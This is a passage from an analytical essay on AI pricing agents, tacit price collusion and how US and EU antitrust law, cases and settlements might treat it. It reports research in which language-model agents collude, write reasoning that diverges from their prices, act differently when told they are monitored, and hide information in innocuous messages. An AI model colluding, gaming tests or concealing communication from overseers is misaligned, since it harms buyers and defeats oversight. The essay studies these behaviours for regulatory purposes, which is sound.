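| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

The instruction to avoid collusion lowered the index but raised the price, so the agents had become worse at making money rather than more competitive. An authority that looked only at profits, or only at the prompt, would think that the instruction had worked.

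In the same paper, such instructions were more effective with GPT-5.4. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.04, barely above cost and 29% below the competitive level. A seller's written ban on collusion is therefore worth little as a defence until somebody has tested it on the model the seller uses.

### Whether written reasoning explains the price

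Many language models write out their reasoning before choosing a price, a record that investigators lack for other software. This record may be unreliable as direct evidence of motive, because several studies from 2026 found large gaps between what agents write and what they do. However, Fish's team found that replacing an agent's notes changed its prices a little.

*Faithful yet Collusive* compared the influences that agents described in their reasoning with those that statistical tests found in their prices. In markets with two sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate descriptions of the nine models and had a Collusion Index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest index, 0.98, and one of the lowest accuracy scores, but it wrote openly about cooperating, so a search for incriminating words would have caught it. The same search would have missed Mistral 7B, which had an index of 0.18 and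 never used cooperative language.

The study measures intent crudely, identifying cooperative reasoning from keywords and counting a price as cooperative if it is above the rival's previous price. Nine models are also too few to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and high prices. But the individual cases show that accurate reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices.

Agents can also write about threats they never carry out. Tran and Yu found that open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, yet none retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of responses and did retaliate. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which does not study pricing, uses the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then choose other actions.

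*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* altered a model's internal calculations while it wrote. The Collusion Index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the change. Another model read the agent's reasoning, and its estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. Seven different judge models also failed to detect the change reliably.

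The experiment shows that an agent's reasoning can look the same while its prices change substantially. It does not show how often this happens when nobody interferes with the model, and a better judge might notice differences that these seven missed. Still, it is a strong reason not to clear a seller just because its agent's reasoning looks innocent.

The reasoning is more useful as a source of claims to test. If an agent writes that it is keeping its price at 1.70 to avoid a price war, an examiner can enter a price cut by a rival into the agent's software to see whether it would retaliate, then test the rival's software the same way. If the agent writes that its supplier charges 1.26, the examiner can check the invoice. Even an apparent confession needs checking, as the notes of the Gemini agents that stayed at 3.00 showed.

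### Whether the test matches the market

The number of situations to test grows very quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their programs' memory. If n sellers each choose from m prices and their programs remember k rounds, there are m^(n × k) possible histories. With 15 prices, two sellers whose programs remember one round have 225 possible histories. Five sellers whose programs remember three rounds have about 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 14,000 years.

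Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a learning program could not handle so many situations either, and would probably use a simplified summary of the market. An examiner can also start from the prices sellers actually charge. With two sellers and 15 prices, one seller can depart from the current price pair in only 28 ways. Following each departure for a few rounds would reveal most simple punishments, but could miss one that begins only after a long series of price cuts. Language models are harder to test thoroughly because their input can include any text.

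Software might also behave differently when it is being tested. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which did the same in emissions tests. In the paper's experiments, telling agents that both their behaviour and their thoughts would be monitored lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.57. An examiner should therefore not tell a language model that it is being tested, and should present invented prices in the same format as real ones.

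The authority can also replay real market histories and check that the software produces the prices in the seller's log. This would catch a seller that submitted a different program from the one it uses. It would not catch a program that recognises unusual prices as a sign of testing, so it would also be valuable to have a cooperating seller cut its price slightly in the real market.

If pricing software keeps learning, a frozen copy shows only how it behaved on the day it was copied. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount that Calvano's team paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning. The Collusion Index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A copy made early in the new pairings would have looked competitive. An authority could collect copies at regular intervals or simulate further learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang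 (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, propose a framework for studying such software, in which each seller chooses both a trained starting policy and a way of adapting it during play.

Sellers will also object that their software is a trade secret. Most of these tests need only the program's outputs, so a seller could keep its code and training data private and provide a system that accepts invented prices. The seller could even replace the prices with arbitrary labels, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures don't use the price values, but then the authority couldn't tell whether the resting price was high.

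The full diagram requires both sellers' responses, but neither seller should see the other's, because knowing exactly how a rival would respond to every price cut would make it much easier to coordinate. The authority would therefore have to combine the two policies itself and keep the result from both sellers.

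## When parallel pricing becomes an agreement in US law

An examiner who runs both sellers' frozen policies may be able to prove that each program punishes the other's price cuts, but that alone would probably not be enough to win a price-fixing case in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three terms as requiring an agreement.

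People who argue that autonomous coordination is lawful start from Section 1's requirement of an agreement. They say that people make an agreement only by committing themselves to a common plan, and that separate programs adapting to each other's prices don't commit anyone to such a plan. Nobody seriously disputes the requirement, but lawyers disagree about whether sellers can agree without communicating and whether a program can make an agreement for a seller.

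### Agreement without words

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals court decision about hotel-pricing software, repeats the usual definitions of an agreement, including a "unity of purpose", a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, meaning that a court does not ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

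None of these definitions requires anyone to speak. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) recounts the Supreme Court case Interstate Circuit (1939). A cinema chain that dominated first-run films in several Texas cities wrote to film distributors, demanding that they make competing second-run cinemas charge more. Every letter listed all the recipients. No distributor had a reason to comply alone, but each would profit if they all did. The Court found a conspiracy because the distributors had joined the scheme knowing that the chain had invited them to act together.

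In Theatre Enterprises (1954), distributors all refused to supply first-run films to a suburban cinema. Each had its own reason to refuse, since downtown cinemas drew bigger crowds, and the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour does not conclusively establish an agreement. In Matsushita (1986), it held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy does not support an inference of conspiracy.

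Twombly (2007) applied similar reasoning to the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. A plaintiff must now allege facts that make an agreement plausible before it can use discovery, when each side must hand over its records. This is a serious obstacle in cases about pricing software, because the best evidence is usually in the software and the plaintiff must survive a motion to dismiss without it.

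The Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, considered tacit coordination directly in Text Messaging (2015), a case about mobile phone companies. Judge Richard Posner's opinion described follow-the-leader pricing as coordination without an agreement, and Section 1 does not prohibit such coordination. A manager may therefore match a rival's price increase after realising that undercutting the rival would start a price war. The manager has made no agreement, even though both sellers understand what they are doing.

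### Plus factors

A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement has to show parallel conduct and plus factors, which are further evidence that lets a court infer an agreement. The Third Circuit names three kinds of plus factor: a motive to fix prices, actions against a seller's interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. An action is against a seller's interest if it would be irrational in a competitive market. The list is not exhaustive, and courts have also considered exchanges of information, invitations to collude and sudden changes in how an industry does business.

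Motive and actions against self-interest prove little when there are only a few sellers. Each seller in the punishing pair has a motive, since it earns 0.304 a round instead of the competitive 0.223. Each also passes up the extra 0.017 it could earn by cutting its price. But both would be true whether the sellers had agreed or merely anticipated each other's reactions. The Third Circuit has said that in such markets these two factors may show only that the sellers' pricing is interdependent. It has usually given more weight to evidence that competitors exchanged assurances or adopted a common plan.

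The legal scholar Louis Kaplow calls a related problem the paradox of proof. Sellers have less need to break the law to coordinate when market conditions make coordination easier. Suppose there are 100 markets where sellers can see and match each other's prices instantly, and 100 where they cannot. In the transparent markets, 60 groups of sellers keep prices high, 12 of them after secret talks. In the other markets, only 10 groups keep prices high, 9 of them after secret talks. Transparency makes coordination six times as common, but it lowers the chance that a coordinated market involved an agreement from 90% to 20%. Fast pricing software is likely to make this problem worse.

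### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

The idea that tacit coordination could count as an agreement dates back to at least the 1960s. Donald Turner, a law professor, accepted in 1962 that sellers can signal agreement by their actions as well as by words. Posner went further in 1969, comparing tacit coordination to a newspaper advertisement that offers $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer and can claim the money without having spoken to the owner. In Posner's analogy, a seller makes an offer by restricting its output, and its rivals accept by restricting theirs.

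Turner and Posner agreed, according to Sethi, that tacit coordination is joint conduct, but they disagreed about the consequences of prohibiting it. Turner opposed a ban because he thought that a seller with few rivals chooses its most profitable price like any other business, but cannot avoid taking their reactions into account. If one of 100 equal sellers doubles its sales at its rivals' expense, each rival loses about 1% of its business, whereas if one of three does so, each rival loses half and is bound to react.

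Kaplow argues that the law should focus on whether sellers coordinated their prices, since sellers can send the same message through prices as through words. On that view, two sellers whose agents punish each other's price cuts could be liable. Posner's own opinion in Text Messaging shows how far the courts are from adopting this view.

### Whether a court could order anything

Even if tacit coordination were an agreement, a court would need some way to stop it. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, asked in Clamp-All (1988) how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The same problem arose in a 2011 case against petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, where prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The stations asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed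 that this would make no sense. If a court set the prices itself, it would become a price regulator.

Sethi replies that a court can prohibit a type of algorithm without setting any price. It could order a seller to delete a rule, retrain a program or leave a shared pricing service. Amazon reportedly switched one pricing algorithm on and off at least eight times, so removing such software would not necessarily stop a business from operating.

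The reply works in the model market. Suppose a court ordered both sellers in the punishing pair to use software that always picks the most profitable price for the current round, given the rival's last price. Starting from 1.70, one seller would charge 1.57, the other would respond with 1.52, and the first would then drop to 1.49. Prices would soon settle at about 1.47 without the court naming that price. But the court would still have to check the costs the sellers entered, because a seller that falsely entered a unit cost of 1.26 could stay at 1.70.

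Sethi's own proposals are less convincing. One would stop learning programs from seeing rivals' past prices, but in Abada and Lambin's experiments, programs with too little memory to make threats still reached high prices. Another would penalise a program during training when its strategy looks collusive, which might only train it to collude in ways that are harder to detect. For software with written rules, Sethi would treat any price based on a rival's as collusive. But when a rival changes its price slightly, a competing seller in the model market moves its own price by about 40% as much, and in Musolff's Amazon data, rules that undercut the cheapest rival initially lowered prices.

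Turner and Breyer's objection is therefore weaker for software than for people, because a court can at least describe the conduct it wants to stop. Being able to describe the conduct does not establish that it was an agreement.

Sethi defines a tacit agreement as coordination through an avoidable practice that has no real benefit and that courts can practically prohibit. The examples involve messages between competitors. In United States v. Foley, the host of a private dinner for estate agents announced a plan to raise commission from 6% to 7%, and several guests later did the same. In the Airline Tariff Publishing case, airlines posted future fares on a shared system and postponed the increases if rivals did not match them. The government objected that travellers could not yet buy tickets at those fares, and the airlines settled.

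The punishing pair is different because buyers actually pay the price of 1.70. But the airline case suggests looking for brief price increases when hardly anyone is shopping. If a program raised its price for a few seconds in the middle of the night and a rival's program responded, the price would look much more like a message. Even then, a court might want evidence that somebody at the company knew about it.

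### Whose intent counts

In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said that when a model designs the pricing rule, intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to the system and rely on it. Prosecutors would ask what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, and it would not matter who wrote the code. A Sherman Act crime requires intentional conduct, but the defendant need not have known it was illegal. Glad stressed that the speech did not announce a theory for bringing charges.

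In the speech's example, two competitors adopt the same pricing model, supply it with confidential data and follow its recommendations. The case against them would begin with evidence that each understood its data would shape the other's prices. Glad adds that many AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so even a general-purpose model could link competitors who knew this. The shared-model pair would not fit either example merely by making the same forecasting errors.

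Neither manager in the punishing pair knows what the software has learned, so neither has an intention to coordinate under Glad's test. Suppose one manager later has the program tested, sees that it punishes price cuts, and keeps using it. Under the reasoning in Text Messaging, that would still not be an agreement, because a manager who personally followed the same strategy would not have made one. Attributing the program's strategy to its owner therefore removes the objection that software has no mind, but it does not turn tacit coordination into an agreement.

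Sethi argues that intent is unnecessary and quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that good intentions will not save an otherwise objectionable restraint. Brandeis was right, but he was discussing whether an exchange's written trading rule was reasonable, and nobody doubted that the exchange's members had adopted it. The quotation therefore does not show that competitors can agree without anyone knowing.

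### Two decisions about the same hotel software

American courts have not yet decided a case about separate programs that learned to coordinate. The leading cases concern hub-and-spoke arrangements, where competitors use a common supplier. To prove a horizontal price-fixing agreement in such cases, plaintiffs must show a "rim", an understanding among the competitors themselves.

Two appeals courts have considered pricing software from one company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but they dropped that claim on appeal and argued instead that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised room prices.

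The court replied that a licence to use software did not restrict how any hotel competed for guests. The hotels remained free to reject the recommendations and had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2014. The guests also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential information to recommend another's prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) objected to the court's demand for a causal link between the licences and a restraint on the hotel market. In April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

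Three months later, the Third Circuit allowed a claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels to continue. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) identifies the ruling as the first federal appeals decision to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | An understanding among the hotels |
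| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that recommendations used it | Alleged to shape every hotel's recommendations |
| Recommendations accepted, according to Cendyn | 90% | 90% |
| Overriding a recommendation | Required permission | Required permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on overrides |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Claim can proceed |

The most important allegation supporting the rim was that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on its competitors' current, unpublished prices and occupancy, and knew that the others knew this too. The letters in Interstate Circuit gave their recipients similar knowledge by listing everyone who received them. The guests also alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override its rates only in cases of need and extreme circumstances. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company had led discussions with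 hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

Market data supported the allegation. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casinos have an extra reason to fill rooms because guests also gamble, and these hotels had historically discounted rooms to attract guests. The court found their failure to cut rates so suspicious that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

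Other explanations are possible. According to one of the court's footnotes, gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%, so casinos may have had less reason to give rooms away. The Hard Rock, one of the defendants, opened in 2018 and mostly filled more rooms over time, so it may have taken guests from the others. That would help explain their lower occupancy, but not their higher rates.

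The court had to accept the allegations as true at this stage, so its decision does not establish that any of this happened or how the software works. The court also accepted that competitors may use the same software independently, as petrol stations might use the same spreadsheet. The plaintiffs will need stronger evidence at later stages.

*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) identifies a potential conflict between the two appeals courts. The conflict is narrower than the results suggest. Sethi reads *Gibson* as ruling that separate subscriptions cannot create a rim, but the Ninth Circuit said it was not deciding whether the hotels had agreed among themselves, and wrote that such an agreement would undoubtedly be illegal. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino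 Hotels* (2026) accordingly describes the Atlantic City case as the first appeals decision to directly address what plaintiffs must allege about a rim.

### The RealPage settlement

The litigation over RealPage's rental software also centred on confidential data. In 2023 a district court in Tennessee let a group of private lawsuits proceed. The court said the most persuasive evidence of an agreement was the allegation that each landlord supplied its data knowing that competitors would do the same, and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend their rents. Courts later let similar claims proceed against Yardi, another rental software company, and MultiPlan, which recommends how much health insurers should pay for treatment.

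In November 2025 RealPage settled the Justice Department's civil case. According to Glad, the consent judgment has these terms:

- RealPage may use only historical rental data that is at least twelve months old.
- It may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state.
- A court-appointed monitor will oversee its compliance.
- It must follow an antitrust compliance policy approved by the department.
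- It must cooperate in the continuing case against landlords.

Two large landlords, Cortland and Greystar, had already settled with the department. The judgment does not ban pricing software. RealPage said the department had approved its past and planned product changes as legal, and it has separately challenged a New York law on pricing algorithms.

Restricting confidential data may not be enough to restore competition. Sethi describes how a vendor could recommend small price increases to every client at once and track each client's own sales. It could keep recommending increases until profits stopped rising, without combining the clients' data. The only other information the vendor would need is each client's price, which is public.

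The Justice Department had presented Lease Rent Options, RealPage's older product, as a better alternative because it relied on public information about competitors. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test favoured coordination among that product's users too. This result does not prove that the users had an agreement, but it is a good reason to check rents after the settlement as well as the data the software receives.

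### A claim against the punishing pair

Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus among courts that claims of an agreement among a pricing vendor's users can survive if the competitors supplied confidential information that the vendor pooled to recommend prices, and that courts will otherwise dismiss them. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* (2026) emphasizes whether each competitor knew that the others' recommendations used its data.

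The punishing pair share no vendor and exchange no confidential data. Each seller runs its own software and reads the other's price from a public website. Before discovery, a plaintiff could show that both prices are high and perhaps that they rose together. It could also point to the small number of sellers and the speed of their software, but tacit coordination is easiest under those same conditions. Under Twombly, a court would probably dismiss the claim before anyone had examined the programs.

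Suppose the plaintiff somehow obtained both frozen policies and proved that each program punishes price cuts. This would rule out the innocent explanation in Theatre Enterprises, where each distributor would have made the same choice whatever the others did. But it would show only that the sellers' prices are interdependent, which current law permits. It would not distinguish an agreement from tacit coordination, because the programs would respond the same way in either case.

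A claim would be much stronger if the sellers' managers had discussed which software to install, or if one had told the other that its program would match any price increase. Glad observes that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how a pricing tool works, and any of them could report it. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in January 2026, but whistleblowers cannot reveal an understanding if the sellers never reached one.

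The case against the stuck pair is weaker still, since neither program responds to the other. In the leader-and-learner pair, the leader may be able to predict exactly how the learner will react, but the learner's choice of its most profitable price is not an agreement.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, so the commission would have to be willing to bring the case itself.

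The main obstacle is the 1984 decision usually called Ethyl, about companies that made lead additives for petrol. The FTC had challenged practices it thought helped them keep prices high, including giving customers advance notice of price increases. The companies had adopted these practices separately, and a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's order. The court described the structure of a market with few sellers as a condition and not a "method" of competition. Without a tacit agreement, the FTC would need some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason.

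The FTC's case against Amazon shows what might meet that standard. As Sethi recounts, the FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm, Project Nessie, to predict whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised its price when they seemed likely to follow, and reversed the increase if they did not. It also alleges that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched Nessie off when regulators were paying closer attention. In 2024 a district court allowed the claim to continue, relying on the allegations of anticompetitive intent.

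Amazon's alleged role resembles the leader's in the leader-and-learner pair. Section 5 suits such a case well because the FTC can act against the leader without showing that its rivals took part. A seller that posted a high price by mistake would not share the leader's purpose.

The punishing pair is harder to fit within Ethyl. Neither seller set out to weaken competition, and both can say they bought pricing software to save time and respond to demand. The FTC could argue that this reason justifies automated pricing but not the learned punishment. It would have a better case if it first showed a seller the results of a frozen-policy test and identified another program that did the same useful work without punishing price cuts. A seller that kept the original program would then find it harder to explain why. No court has approved this approach for separate learning programs.

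### Which statistical findings could help

Under Matsushita, a statistical finding helps prove an agreement only if it is more likely when sellers have agreed than when they have acted lawfully. The table lists findings that, together with other evidence, could support an inference of agreement.

| Finding | What it could support | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices start moving together after years of independent pricing | Parallel conduct and a sudden change of practice | A common change in costs or demand |
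| High calibrated regret | Action against self-interest | Poor software, or fear of a price war |
| Frozen policies that punish price cuts | A reason for each seller to keep its price high | Tacit coordination |
| A conduct test that favours joint profit among one vendor's users | A link between the vendor and high prices | Errors in the demand estimates or in the vendor's model |
| Users' prices that rise as more competitors adopt the same software | A link between the vendor and high prices | An error in the vendor's model |

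Calibrated regret closely matches the legal idea of acting against self-interest, since both concern profit that a seller gave up. But the Third Circuit gives such evidence less weight in markets with few sellers, and the stuck pair would fail the audit too.

Sethi prefers a price-adoption test that Harrington proposed in 2025. It measures whether the average price charged by a vendor's clients rises as more firms adopt the software, after allowing for changes in costs and demand. According to Sethi, it will rise if and only if the vendor is helping its clients coordinate, because independent recommendations should not depend on who else uses the software.

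A positive result is good evidence that the software raises prices, but it does not prove an agreement. Suppose a vendor's model puts μ at 0.40 when it is really 0.25, and recommends the price it calculates to be most profitable for each client individually. If only one seller in the model market used the software, it would charge about 1.64 and its rival about 1.54. If both used it, each would charge about 1.70. The clients' price rises with adoption because each recommendation responds to a rival that is also charging too much, although the vendor never tries to maximise their joint profit.

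The most useful test in a hub-and-spoke case might be an experiment on the vendor's software. An examiner could change one hotel's unpublished occupancy from 70% to 95%, leave every public price alone, and see whether the software recommends a different rate to another hotel. If it does, and repeated runs rule out chance, the vendor is using the first hotel's confidential data to price the second hotel's rooms. The plaintiffs would still have to prove from contracts, sales presentations or messages that both hotels knew about this.

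## Concerted practice and collective dominance in European law

Two rules of European law may reach further than Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements, so an authority can win without proving that the sellers agreed. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination alone. British law contains nearly identical prohibitions.

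### Cooperation short of an agreement

The European Court of Justice gave the classic definition of a concerted practice in Dyestuffs (1972), as coordination that stops short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. The Court held that parallel prices were not in themselves a concerted practice, but could be strong evidence of one if they created conditions unlike those normal for the market. The case concerned chemical companies that had raised the price of dyes three times between 1964 and 1967, by nearly the same percentages and at nearly the same time. They had announced the later increases in advance, so each could see how the others would respond before committing itself.

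The punishing pair also avoids much of the risk of competition. A seller that charges 1.70 has little reason to fear that its rival will undercut it, because the rival's program has learned that price cuts are unprofitable. But neither seller announces anything in advance, and buyers can pay the posted price at once. It is hard to say who is "knowingly" cooperating when neither manager knows what the software has learned.

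In Suiker Unie (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court of Justice held that each firm must decide its own conduct independently, but may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. It may not have any direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans. The European Commission repeats these principles in its 2023 horizontal guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

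Under Suiker Unie, sellers may adapt to the conduct they expect from competitors as well as to past conduct. A seller that stays at 1.70 because a cut would start a price war is adapting to what it expects its rival to do. The Court did not limit this freedom to the response that is most profitable in a single round, which is the benchmark economists use to separate competition from coordination. Learned punishment is therefore probably lawful under Suiker Unie unless the prices themselves count as contact.

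Arguably, they do. The Commission warns in its horizontal guidelines that exchanging information can help firms collude if it lets one firm signal how it would react to another's conduct. A program that drops to 1.47 after every cut by its rival shows the rival how it will react to the next one.

### Parallel prices with another plausible explanation

The Court had dealt with a similar argument in *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), usually called Wood Pulp II. Wood pulp producers had announced quarterly prices to buyers at about the same time and at similar levels. The Court ruled that announcing a price to buyers is market conduct and does not reduce a producer's uncertainty about its competitors, because the producer cannot be sure what they will do next.

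Software weakens the factual basis for this reasoning. After a rival has responded to hundreds of price cuts in the same way, a program can predict the next response almost perfectly. However, it learned this from prices that the rival was offering to buyers, so the ruling still seems to protect it. The protection would be much weaker for a price that no buyer could use.

Wood Pulp II also set the standard for inferring a concerted practice from prices. Parallel conduct proves such a practice only if there is no plausible explanation other than concertation, meaning contact through which the firms coordinate. Two expert reports commissioned by the Court gave other explanations, including that there were few large producers and that buyers compared prices and passed the information on. The Court set aside the Commission's finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices.

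Independent learning can be another plausible explanation for high prices. Calvano's programs reached them without any contact, and so did many later ones. Each such experiment makes it harder to prove concertation from prices alone, so defendants can use the research that alarmed competition authorities as some of their best evidence.

But a general possibility should not be enough, because the explanation has to fit the facts of the case. Conjeaud's Q-learning programs each needed a million updates, so two shops that reprice once a day and reached 1.70 within three months did not learn that price from scratch in the market. Training in a private simulation does not easily explain the price either, since most of the programs that Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained separately stopped charging high prices against a new rival. A language model is a more plausible explanation because it can charge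 a high price from the first round.

An authority could test whether independent learning explains the prices by rerunning both sellers' programs from the day they were installed, using the recorded costs and demand and allowing no contact. If 60 of 100 runs ended near 1.70, independent learning would be a credible explanation, but if none did, the sellers would need a better one. The programs may choose prices for which the records contain no sales, so the test would be only as reliable as the model used to estimate demand at those prices.

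The sellers may sometimes have to explain their conduct. In *Case T-3/89* (1991), an EU court ruled that firms must do so once the Commission has detailed and consistent evidence that only an agreement or concerted practice can explain it. The Commission must produce that evidence first. Showing only that both prices are high would not be enough against the punishing pair, because the stuck and high-cost pairs produce the same prices without any coordination.

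### Whether anybody has to know

Two judgments from July 1999, Anic and Hüls, concerned plastics producers that had met regularly to discuss target prices. The Court explained that a concerted practice consists of contact between firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between them. It made the link easier to prove by presuming that a firm that takes part in an exchange of information and stays in the market uses what it has learned, unless the firm proves otherwise.

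This presumption would not help against the punishing pair, because the sellers never exchanged any information. But agents might exchange information themselves. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. If two pricing agents hid next week's prices in the same way, an authority that decoded the messages would have evidence of contact and could presume that the contact affected their prices.

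The owners might be liable without knowing about the messages. Under European law, a company is responsible for the actions of an employee authorised to act for it, even if its managers were unaware of them. The Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant under the firm's direction or control in its horizontal guidelines, and says that firms cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm determined their prices.

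The rule for independent contractors is less strict. In VM Remonts (2016), a case about bids to supply food to Latvian schools, the Court held that a firm is liable for a contractor's collusion in three situations: the contractor was under its direction or control, the firm knew of the collusive aims and intended to contribute, or it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A shop that rents pricing software from an outside supplier could argue that this rule should apply, but its defence would be weak if the supplier had warned it that the agents send each other messages.

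Eturas (2016) shows how a firm can join a concerted practice by doing nothing. The company Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message through it, saying online discounts would be limited to 3%, and then changed the software to apply the limit. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but had to take extra steps.

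The Court ruled that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as regular discounts above the limit. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, although other evidence might support that conclusion. If an agency did not know about the message, the technical limit alone did not show that it had taken part.

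Suppose the supplier of the shared model notifies both sellers in the shared-model pair that its software will no longer price below 1.65 unless the seller changes the setting. If both read the notice and leave the setting alone, a court could presume a concerted practice under Eturas. The identical setting would not be enough if neither had opened the notice. The record of who opened it could therefore matter more than any statistical comparison of the sellers' prices.

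The punishing pair has no such message. Treating each program as its owner's employee would make the owners responsible for what the programs did, but the programs only set and observed prices. To bring the pair within Article 101, a court would have to treat learning from a rival's reactions as a form of contact, which would leave little of the freedom to adapt that Suiker Unie recognised.

### What the Commission says about algorithms

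In the 2023 horizontal guidelines, the Commission accepts that firms may independently use algorithms to monitor competitors' prices and set their own. It objects when firms use algorithms to monitor an existing cartel, because the software can spot a price cut immediately and make punishment more effective. It also considers "collusion by code", in which firms use algorithms to agree on prices or other essential terms, a restriction of competition by object, meaning that an authority need not prove harmful effects.

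*The new horizontal guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, states that firms may feed public data into pricing software, but that combining their sensitive information in one supplier's tool could amount to collusion. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains that even one-way disclosure of sensitive information to a competitor can be a concerted practice if the competitor requested or merely accepted it.

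Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, summarises the guidelines as saying that using an algorithm to carry out a pricing rule is likely to fall under Article 101 even if the parties never explicitly agree to align their future prices. Taken literally, this would cover a shop that programs its software to undercut the cheapest rival by one percent, which can't be right if firms may independently use software to respond to competitors' prices. The summary makes more sense for a rule that competitors knowingly share, such as a common instruction in one supplier's tool.

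The two punishing agents react to public prices, run on separate software and follow no common rule. "Collusion by code" describes them poorly, because their owners did not use the programs to agree on anything.

### Cases about pricing software

European authorities have brought several cases involving pricing software, but in each, people had arranged the coordination. The British poster sellers first agreed not to undercut each other, then programmed their pricing software. In 2021 the Spanish competition authority fined estate agents and software companies a total of €1.25 million for coordinating commissions and other terms through a scheme they had built into shared software.

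In 2018, the Commission fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of about €111 million for making online retailers keep their prices up. The manufacturers intervened when a retailer offered a low price. Because many other retailers used software that automatically followed competitors' prices, removing one discount could raise prices across the market. The Commission did not fine the retailers whose software had followed those prices. It would make sense to treat a learning agent that merely responds to its leader's price in the same way.

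France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered newer agents in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). Companies told it that AI agents might coordinate tacitly if online shops used them to set prices and there were only a few different agents. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. One online retailer warned that optimisation could keep prices aligned even if nobody intended to collude.

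The authority's opinion concerns agents that help people shop, which could not yet complete purchases in France. The authority concluded that these agents could not yet negotiate or fully represent a buyer, and that their role was too limited for algorithmic cartels. This conclusion provides much less reassurance about ordinary pricing software, which can raise prices without negotiating with anyone. The authority recommended making full use of existing law and, if further measures were needed, preferring guidelines to new legislation.

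### Dominance without an agreement

Article 102 does not require proof of contact between firms. The main difficulty in applying it is that firms must hold a dominant position before their conduct can be an abuse. Collective dominance exists when legally independent firms act together on a market and can largely ignore the reactions of competitors, customers and consumers.

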